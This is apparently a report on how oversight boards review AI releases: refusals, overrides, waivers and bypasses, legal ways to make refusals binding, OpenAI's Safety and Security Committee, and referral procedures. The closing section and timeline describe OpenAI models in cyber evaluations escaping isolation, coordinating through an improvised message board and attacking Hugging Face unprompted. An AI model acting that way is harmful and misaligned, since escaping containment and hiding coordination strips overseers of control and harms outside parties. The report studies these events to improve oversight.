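# Override Procedures and Recorded Dissent in Oversight Boards for AI Decisions

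## Review boards, refusals and overrides: the basic terms

In AI governance, a review body is a board, committee, panel or officer that examines a proposed AI release or use before it goes ahead. AI developers have such bodies, and so do some governments, whose departments use AI for work such as matching faces in background checks. Reviewers read test results and risk assessments, question the people behind the project, and then approve the proposal, ask for changes or turn it down. An organisation can settle in advance who decides when reviewers turn a proposal down and someone senior wants to go ahead anyway, but AI developers have mostly left this vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

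### Who does the reviewing

The simplest arrangement is an expert panel of the organisation's own staff. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one such panel, the Sensitive Uses team, which reviews projects that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

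A company can instead give the job to a committee of its board of directors, the body that appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee has the authority, along with the full board, to delay a model release until safety concerns are addressed.

Reviewers may also belong to a separate legal entity outside the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded by Meta through a trust and can reverse the company's decisions about what users may post. An outside trust can also act indirectly by choosing some of a company's directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

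Public agencies also use review boards. In the Australian state of New South Wales, agencies must refer any system they have rated as high or critical risk to a committee of independent experts and public servants, but the agencies keep full authority over the decision, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

### One release, from objection to bypass

To illustrate the terms, suppose a company has built an AI assistant that reads patients' messages to a clinic, flags the urgent ones and drafts replies. Company rules require a panel of five reviewers to review every new product. The rules also allow the chief executive to go ahead despite the panel's decision by giving reasons in writing.

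Before the panel meets, a test engineer writes to its chair that the assistant missed 6 of 200 urgent messages. This is an *objection*, a concern that a member, employee or outside reviewer states. It counts as an objection whether or not the review body later refuses, and it does not stop anything by itself.

The panel votes four to one that the company may not release the assistant until it misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages. This is a *refusal*, a review body's formal decision that a proposal may not go ahead, or may not go ahead yet. A delay counts because the team cannot release the assistant when it planned to.

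The effect of a refusal depends on the rules around it. A *binding refusal* is one that those who run the project may not disregard, either in law or under the organisation's own rules. In American medical research, for example, an institutional review board examines studies on human subjects. The federal rule, eCFR's *Review by institution*, lets officials of the institution turn down a study that the board has approved, but does not let them approve one that it has not. An *advisory opinion* is a view that the decision-maker must hear but may reject. On 22 June 2026, the Australian federal government announced a committee to give agencies non-binding advice on high-risk uses of AI before they deploy them (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). In the invented company, the refusal binds the product team but not the chief executive, so it makes little sense to call a refusal binding without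 saying whom it binds.

The fifth panel member disagreed and voted for release. She thinks that clinics now leave messages unread for days, and that this delay hurts more patients than the assistant's misses would. At her request, the minutes include her name, her vote and her argument. This is a *recorded dissent*, which means a disagreement entered in the official record under the dissenter's name or role, with reasons. If the panel had approved the assistant, a dissent could have opposed release. If she had only complained to a colleague afterwards, her disagreement would not have been a recorded dissent.

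The product manager *appeals*, which means she asks the panel, or a body above it, to examine the refusal again. She brings a second round of tests, but the appeal fails. If it had succeeded, reviewers would have replaced the refusal with an approval.

The chief executive then orders the release. This is an *override*, a decision by someone with authority to go ahead despite a refusal or an adverse advisory opinion. Unlike a successful appeal, it leaves the refusal in place. The chief executive may agree with the panel's facts, including the miss rate, but judge the product worth the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and accept it. He is the *override owner*, the named person who orders the override and answers for its results. The *override record* documents the refusal, the decision to override it, the reasons, the owner and any conditions, such as a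 nurse reading every draft reply for the first three months.

A *waiver* is a written exemption from a requirement, which a named official grants for a stated case. People often confuse waivers with overrides, but a waiver lifts the requirement before anyone can fail it, so there is no refusal to override. For example, a company might require an outside security test for anything that handles patient data, but the testing firm has no free slot until autumn. The head of security then signs an exemption for two clinics that lasts until 1 October.

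Sometimes the requirement in question is the review itself. Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes it, three senior defence officials must approve certain systems before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve them before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in case of "urgent military need". (The directive may not keep this form: the Pentagon was planning a revision in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).)

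After watching all this, a different team in the invented company adds the same drafting feature to a booking product that clinics already use, calls the change a routine update, and never tells the panel. This is a *bypass*, which means going ahead without the review that the rules require, so the panel never issues a refusal. Patients face much the same risk as they do from the first product, but there is no override owner and no record, and a count of the company's overrides that year would include only the first product's.

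Schuett and colleagues describe a real case that comes close to this. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first.

Auditors use the word "override" for something worse than it means in this report. COSO, a committee whose guidance on internal control is standard among accountants, defines "management override" as overruling prescribed procedures for illegitimate purposes, such as personal gain or making results look better than they are. Managers who do this usually don't document it. COSO uses a separate term, "management intervention", for an open departure from the rules for a legitimate purpose, and considers some provision for it necessary because no process can anticipate every condition. In COSO's terms, the chief executive's order,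 which included written reasons, is intervention, while the second team's concealed update is closer to override.

If the chief executive overrode every refusal for the next three years, or if most teams learned to describe their products as updates, the panel would still meet and vote. The company would then have *nominal oversight*, a formal review process that no longer changes decisions.

### Five design questions

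An early attempt to set out how a company might build such a body is the paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, which appeared as a preprint in April 2023. It predates the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, after which the twelve developers in the study by Stelling and colleagues published their safety policies. Schuett and colleagues divide the problem into five questions:

1. What responsibilities should the board have? It might advise the directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments or serve as a contact for whistleblowers.
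2. What should its legal structure be? A board inside the company gets information more easily, but managers can disband it, and its members have less protection when their advice is unwelcome. An outside board is more independent and can hold the company to a contract, at the price of knowing less about how the place works.
3. Who should sit on it? This includes how members join and leave. The authors would not allow anyone to remove a member over the substance of a decision.
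4. How should it make decisions, and should they be binding?
5. What resources does it need? A company that pays the board directly gains leverage over it. A company that supplies the board's information can delay it, slant it or bury the important part in a long document.

The authors warn that even rules that look administrative can change outcomes. If a board needs too large a majority or too high a quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid vote), it may be unable to adopt some decisions, which biases it towards inaction. Who benefits depends on what happens when the board makes no decision. Deadlock stops a study under a rule like the one for medical research, but it lets a release go ahead if the rule allows release unless the panel refuses.

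Schuett and colleagues argue that a board with legally binding powers is likely to be more effective at reducing risks to an acceptable level, and that setting one up is a more credible commitment to safety and ethics. But they expect many companies to oppose such a board because it would undermine their own power, and they note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. They also think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Even an outside board with a contract could not force a company to comply; at worst, the company would be liable for breach of contract.

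The argument about effectiveness was a prediction. The only example given of an ethics board with binding powers was Meta's, and its cases concern users' posts, which are a poor guide to how a board would handle a model release. The opposing arguments address whether a company would or could agree to be bound, but not whether a board with binding powers would decide well.

The paper briefly addresses overrides. The authors write that if a board can make binding decisions, someone must specify whether the company can override them and under what conditions. Their example is a contract that lets the directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. If the ethics board refused a release by a two-thirds vote, the directors would need a two-thirds vote to override it. Where a board has no legal force, the authors point to other ways of putting pressure on the company.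 The board can publish its decision, members can resign, employees can threaten to leave and shareholders can campaign.

### The case against each extreme

If the chief executive can set aside any refusal without penalty or explanation, the product team has little reason to fix what the panel dislikes and would do better to spend the time persuading the chief executive. Good reviewers will probably notice this and find other work.

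Advice can still change projects. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the New South Wales committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year, and that all of the projects needed changes to pass. They included health and emergency services projects and a face-matching system for checks on people who work with children. That is a respectable record for a committee whose advice is not binding. It is weaker evidence that advice works when an agency resists it, because the figure does not show how many agencies wanted to go ahead unchanged, or what would have happened if one had insisted.

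A panel that nobody can override may still be wrong. If the dissenting member in the invented company had the better argument, the refusal leaves patients waiting for days, and anyone is unlikely to trace the harm back to the panel's vote. Reviewers have a reason to refuse too often, because a bad release produces complaints and identifiable victims, while most people harmed by a mistaken refusal never learn what they missed.

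A board can also be slow. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and a company with an urgent security fix cannot wait for the next meeting. A board can also be captured, meaning that some interest comes to control it. The company is the obvious candidate because it can use money and appointments, but a rival or a determined faction also gains more from winning seats when the board has more power.

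A board's lack of accountability is harder to fix than its slowness. Directors answer to shareholders and ministers answer to voters, but board members whom nobody may remove over their decisions answer to nobody for the consequences of a mistaken refusal. Schuett and colleagues want members to have this protection because it frees them to refuse honestly. They concede that a board with substantial powers would need oversight. They suggest a central organisation to watch over several companies' boards, but leave the idea for later research.

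Existing rules differ on overrides. Under the medical research rule, officials cannot approve a study that a review board has refused. Good studies can be lost this way, but no hospital can go ahead with a dangerous one that the board has rejected. The weapons directive allows faster action in urgent cases and relies on one senior official's judgement to keep such cases from becoming routine. A company can also choose something in between, allowing an override only if a matching majority of directors votes for it or a named owner writes down the reasons. How demanding these conditions should be depends a good deal on whether the company can undo the release. It can switch off the clinic assistant the next morning if the panel turns out to have been right, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) once it has published them.

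## How to make a board's refusal legally binding

A refusal binds the people at the top of a company only when they cannot rewrite the rule by themselves and somebody they do not control can enforce it. In the invented company, the panel's refusal stopped the product team but not the chief executive, because the rules let him go ahead if he gave written reasons. The directors could try to bind him too by deleting that override clause, but this would do little if he could restore it the following week.

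Six legal instruments meet this test to different degrees. They run here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Nobody directly, though authorities or investors can sue over misleading statements | Management | Criticism, sometimes a claim for deception |
| Board resolution or bylaw | The directors, and shareholders in the case of a bylaw | The directors by a new vote; shareholders can also change bylaws | Discipline or dismissal of the executive; a court may set some acts aside |
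| Contract between entities | The other party | Both parties together | Damages, or a court order to comply |
| Special share class | The holder of the shares | Directors and shareholders, with the holder's consent | A court can block or undo the act |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator | The regulator and the company together | A court order, or a fresh look at whatever the regulator allowed in return |
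| Statute | The authority that the statute names | The legislature | The statutory penalty, such as a fine or loss of funding |

The order is only rough, since a precise contract with a determined counterparty can protect a refusal better than a statute that nobody enforces.

### What each instrument adds

If the clinic company promises on its website to release nothing that its panel has refused, and then breaks the promise, the panel usually cannot take it to court. The promise still carries some legal risk, because authorities can sue a company that misleads the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' hack of another firm, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive. OpenAI replied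 that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

A board resolution, a formal vote of the directors, binds the chief executive because the directors can dismiss him, but they can reverse it themselves at their next meeting. A bylaw, one of the company's standing internal rules, is a little firmer because shareholders can also enforce it. But in most Delaware companies the directors can amend the bylaws on their own.

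If the rule is in a contract, the company needs the other party's agreement to change it. The clinic company might move its panel into a separate foundation and promise the foundation in writing that it will release nothing without the panel's approval. If the company broke that promise, the foundation could claim damages. The foundation could also ask a judge to order the company to hold the release, which would help patients more than a payment to the foundation. But judges can refuse to grant such orders, and the foundation would have to get to court before the product was released.

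A company can use a special class of shares to put the veto in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The certificate can list steps the company may not take without the consent of whoever holds those shares. (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also holds its power to choose directors through a special class of shares.) Investors have long used such vetoes for mergers and new share issues, and a court can often unwind a merger that went ahead without consent. An AI release is harder to undo, especially if outsiders have already copied the model's weights.

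A company usually gives an undertaking to a regulator in return for something it wants, such as permission to restructure. The regulator has no shares in the company and no seat on its board, so it has less reason to overlook a breach than a foundation that is friendly to the company. Its willingness to enforce the undertaking may still vary with its workload and elections.

Of the ways to make a board's refusal legally binding, a statute is the hardest for a company to change, because the company would have to persuade a legislature. A statute also applies to rivals, which answers the common complaint that companies that restrain themselves voluntarily lose business to less careful ones.

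### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee relies on several of these instruments. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Claims Journal (2026) describes a public benefit corporation as a business that must consider interests other than its shareholders', although its board decides how to weigh them. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company and about a quarter of its stock.

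State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware could have objected to the restructuring. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments made to California in numbered paragraphs, which are unusually specific about the committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists mostly similar conditions, including the committee's power to halt a release.

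**The mission-only duty (paragraph 8).** On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rules out considering shareholders' financial interests. If holding back a model for three months would lose $500 million in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors could not. They could still argue that the money would fund research that serves the mission, and a court might find it hard to distinguish that argument from weighing the lost sales.

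The duty also depends on the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The memorandum ties the mission to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the tax form alone does not change the directors' duty. But a mission of benefiting humanity could let a director support an early release if they think it would benefit people most.

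Paragraph 9 requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the Foundation's committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. This right must be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring. A written decision of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, sets out the committee's underlying authority.

OpenAI could have attached the veto to a special share class, because the Foundation already holds one. The Foundation's Class N shares carry the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing the mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that vote on directors. Releasing a model is not one of the six, so the committee's authority over releases depends on the contract.

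Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". AI companies' safety policies typically set thresholds, such as a level of skill at cyberattacks, and attach safeguards to them. The committee can therefore refuse a release because of a danger that nobody thought of when writing the thresholds. Without this paragraph, a product team could argue that a model below every threshold qualified for release and that the committee had nothing left to decide.

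Paragraphs 9, 11 and 19 set out the duties to notify the Attorney General, who must promptly receive the contract and any material amendment to it. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though no minimum period applies. It must give at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the mission, a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts on those four matters at the Foundation's expense.

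None of these paragraphs requires anyone to report a refusal, or a release that went ahead despite one. The Attorney General's office could ask about either at the regular meetings with OpenAI that paragraph 18 provides for, or use its powers of investigation. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed the company in September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Both routes work better if officials already suspect something.

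Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has agreed in advance to that court's jurisdiction (paragraph 24). Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent (paragraph 27).

If the committee refuses a release and OpenAI Group goes ahead anyway, the Foundation could sue under the contract or remove OpenAI Group's directors. If it did neither, the Attorney General could take the Foundation to court under the memorandum. The attorneys general can also act if the committee, for commercial reasons, fails to halt a dangerous release, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original restructuring plan. The memorandum sets no penalty, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

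The Foundation's board could also avoid a breach by reducing the committee's powers. The board granted those powers in 2024, and presumably it can change them. California would receive notice, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

California's November 2026 lawsuit may not settle how enforceable the memorandum is. The state sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in the same San Francisco court. But the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which an attorney general can use against any company, whether or not it has signed a memorandum.

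### How the committee has used its power

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In an interview after the restructuring, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In May 2026 he testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026)). Many other times, he said, the committee delayed a model by requesting more data before its final review. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

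This is good evidence that the committee affects when models are released, but weaker evidence that its refusals are binding, because a refusal that everyone accepts does not show what would happen if the chief executive wanted to go ahead. The quoted testimony also gives no reasons for the delays and no dates, so they may have come before the memorandum existed.

In the same September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation may be badly placed to enforce a refusal. Kolter was then the only Foundation director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board. If OpenAI Group ignored a refusal, the Foundation directors deciding whether to sue would be almost the same people who ran the company. The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consisted entirely of part-time board members. At Musk's trial,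 Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety".

The coalition also objected to how little OpenAI had published. Outsiders could not read the contract behind the approval right or the 2024 decision that defines the committee's authority, and OpenAI had not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If the contract defines the term narrowly, a product team could truthfully say that many releases fall outside it. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's public policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, did not yet mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

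OpenAI has since addressed part of the complaint about overlapping boards. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He attends OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, lists two such directors out of 11.

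In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to a committee that works in confidence. The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The company had not published the first one when Not For Private Gain completed its September review. The coalition wanted it to disclose when and how the committee had halted or delayed models.

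Investors also have some influence over who runs OpenAI Group. Its shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that this financial interest might bias the committee towards speed.

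### How far Delaware lets directors tie their hands

OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the legal limit that Schuett and colleagues warned about comes from section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law. This section puts the board of directors in charge of the company's business and affairs unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A contract that gives outsiders the final say over releases may therefore take away a decision that the law assigns to the directors.

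The leading case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company. Shortly before it sold shares to the public in 2014, the bank signed an agreement that required its founder's advance consent for 18 categories of decision. A shareholder sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held the consent requirements invalid because together they left the board unable to run the company without the founder's permission. The judge noted that the bank could have lawfully given the founder much the same rights by writing them into its certificate of incorporation or attaching them to a special class of shares.

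Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company make such a contract with current or prospective shareholders in return for whatever minimum payment or other benefit its board approves. The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the approval of named people or bodies. The contract cannot contain anything that would be unlawful in the certificate, and directors still owe their usual duties of loyalty and care.

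Dozens of law professors opposed the change because it lets directors bargain away their authority without a shareholder vote. Its supporters answered that investors had relied on these contracts for years and that the ruling had put ordinary business deals in doubt. The change mostly helps safety boards, but a company could use the same section to give a large investor a veto over safety spending.

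In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late. It treated the consent requirements as voidable, meaning they remained in force unless someone challenged them in time. Because the court decided the case on timing, it did not settle how much authority a board can give up in a contract that section 122(18) does not cover.

OpenAI's arrangement fits these rules fairly well. The mission-only duty is in OpenAI Group's certificate, where section 141(a) allows an exception, and paragraph 8 of the memorandum cites that section. The approval right is in a contract with the Foundation, which is a shareholder.

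The clinic company's panel owns no shares, so a contract between the company and the panel alone would be riskier. The company could instead put the panel's veto in its certificate, which needs a shareholder vote, or sign a contract with a shareholder, perhaps its founder, that bars any release without the panel's approval. Section 122(18) allows such a contract because the approving body does not have to be the shareholder. The contract should also give the panel its own right to sue, since the founder may by then want the release too.

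### Research ethics boards and Meta's Oversight Board

A federal agency enforces the American rule on medical research, 45 CFR 46.112, so enforcement doesn't depend on someone suing. Under the rule, hospital officials cannot approve a study that the ethics board has refused. They can still stop an approved study because it costs too much or embarrasses the hospital, so the board's approval doesn't guarantee that the research will go ahead.

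The rule is a regulation under a statute, and it covers research that the federal government conducts or funds. A hospital that wants the money has to promise in writing to comply, and the government can suspend or end funding if the hospital materially fails to do so. In July 2001, federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on human subjects at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. The officials faulted the university's review process. The ethics board had approved the study, so nobody had overridden a refusal, but the case shows how severe the penalty for breaching the research rules can be.

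Federal agencies can amend the rule but hospitals cannot, and the process is slow. The last major revision began with a public consultation in 2011 and ended with a final rule in 2017. No equivalent rule binds AI developers. A government could create one by making its contracts with AI companies conditional on a review body's approval of each release, though a company with many private customers might decline the contracts.

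Meta's Oversight Board has no statutory basis. In the board's charter, Meta promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts and accounts unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject.

A 2023 case shows the difference between an order and a recommendation. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta left it up because of its news value. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that it suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

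In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its decisions on posts and had acted on about 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for advice, but it counts a small change in wording the same as a costly change of policy, and Meta can choose which recommendations not to act on. Following a decision on a post, such as taking down one video, also costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a major model could cost an AI company a good deal of revenue.

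### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a company's own published policy enforceable. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Since January 2026, developers that have trained a model above a set amount of computation and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. (The law also protects whistleblowers.)

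How much SB 53 helps a review body depends on what the company has written in its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable. The framework mentions the Safety and Security Committee only as a body that sees material updates to the document, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployments. If OpenAI Group released a model that the committee had refused, it would probably breach its contract with the Foundation, but it is much less clear that it would violate SB 53.

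Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches critical capabilities in certain areas, and to work with outside evaluators. Under the newer document, OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says the newer document covers what the law requires, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Penalizing companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less, so a law like SB 53 may produce narrower frameworks than companies would publish voluntarily.

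Companies can also change their frameworks. At OpenAI, several senior officers and an internal safety group may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. The committee receives material updates "for oversight" but has no stated right to reject them. OpenAI must publish each material change and its justification within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a commitment, release a model that the old text would have blocked, and tell the public a few weeks later.

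There has already been one public dispute over the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a new coding model. OpenAI denied this. Nolan put the potential penalties in the millions of dollars, which is little for a company in which the Foundation's minority stake alone is worth close to $200 billion. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably do it more harm.

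A large developer that wanted to bind itself could make better use of SB 53 by committing in its framework not to deploy any model that a named review body has refused, except through a stated override procedure. If the developer then released a refused model without following that procedure, the Attorney General could seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous.

SB 53 penalises a company after the fact and gives no official the power to stop a release. Members of Congress had made three major proposals to let a federal regulator block dangerous models, but none was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

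## How to make sure a refusal stops a release

Even a review body with the legal power to refuse a release can't stop one if the product team never submits its case, or if engineers can ship the product before the review is finished. Preventing this takes routine procedures that determine which cases reach the reviewers, what information they get, what happens if they don't answer, and whether the release software blocks a launch until they decide.

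### Which changes need review

A referral rule lists the changes that a team must send to the review body before going ahead. A numerical trigger is the easiest to enforce. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time a model's effective training compute doubled, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. A tenfold increase includes three doublings, so it would require at least three tests. A company could use the same measure to trigger a review. But this trigger wouldn't cover changes that need no new training. When the second team in the invented company put the drafting feature into a booking product, for example, the model could have stayed the same.

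Test results can also trigger a review. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's policy requires one or more of the company's governance councils to review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Using test results as the trigger lets reviewers focus on the models that look dangerous, but it works only for dangers that somebody thought to test for.

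A referral rule should also specify which stages of development it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment, and describes safeguards for each. A rule that starts at external deployment leaves out the first two stages. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models in internal use, but its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable, largely applies to external deployment, as Not For Private Gain points out. OpenAI says the two documents may also define catastrophic risk differently. A team could therefore be right that one policy doesn't require a review of its project, even though the other does.

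For the clinic company, a sensible list would include any new or retrained model, any new tool or permission (such as sending replies without a nurse), any new group of users, and the removal of any safeguard. The booking product would qualify because it brings in new users.

The product team should not decide whether its own change is on the list, because it bears the delay if it is. The company could give this job to a secretary who works for the panel and reads a short notice of every change. If the company makes 2,000 changes a year, the secretary will have to let teams label most of them routine, then check a sample of those labels. A random check of one in twenty will probably miss any single mislabelled change, but a team that mislabels 20 has about a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

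### The Deployment Safety Board at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. At least one model reached users without the board's review, and a former executive has testified about an attempt to exempt another.

The first episode took place in India in 2022. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing there without waiting for the board's approval. His source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had heard this from others. Microsoft first denied that the tests used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not yet reviewed. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the tests from an employee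 in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board where nobody had mentioned them.

This was a bypass at a partner company, so OpenAI could have missed it even with perfect controls on its own releases. If a partner receives a copy of a model, or access that lets it serve the model to the public, the review has to come before the handover, or the contract has to bar the partner from using it until the board approves.

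The second episode concerns Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a video deposition shown in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*). Hagey describes what appears to be the same episode. In her account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not given that advice.

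Altman testified on 12 May. He disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). This general denial doesn't address what the lawyers had or had not cleared.

Accounts differ on whether the board eventually reviewed the model, and the reported testimony does not settle the question. Murati's testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman, the chief executive, told her of an exemption she believed did not exist. She testified under oath, but she also said that Altman had undermined her, and Altman and the lawyers may have misunderstood each other.

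A written record would have settled the matter in minutes. An exemption from review is a waiver, so the lawyer who grants it should record the model version, the rule, the reason, their own name and the date it ends, and send that record straight to the review body. If the only evidence of an exemption is the word of the person who wants the release, the board should act as if there is no exemption.

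American drug rules require something similar under much greater time pressure. Under 21 CFR 50.23, before a doctor gives an experimental treatment to a dying patient who cannot consent, that doctor and a second one with no part in the study must certify in writing that the case meets set conditions. If there is no time for the second certification, the second doctor must review the decision in writing within five working days of the treatment. An AI company deciding whether a product update needs a safety review can at least require the same written certification and independent check.

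### What the reviewers must know, and when

Reviewers need a description of the change and the test results, including failed tests, as well as a record of incidents and staff objections. The people who want approval usually write the file that reviewers receive, so reviewers should also be able to question the engineers who ran the tests.

They also need this material early. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or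 nuclear power. Still, the proposal would move the decision from just before release to while the model is still in training.

The Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows why the earlier date matters. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to see their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline, partly from OpenAI's technical report.

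| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents in separate test environments communicated through an improvised message board | A team noticed as early as May but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious agent activity continued | Responders linked it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
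| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff patched the server; rebuilding the service also wiped the message board |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | The company had decided to restart after three days |
| A weekend in July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible |
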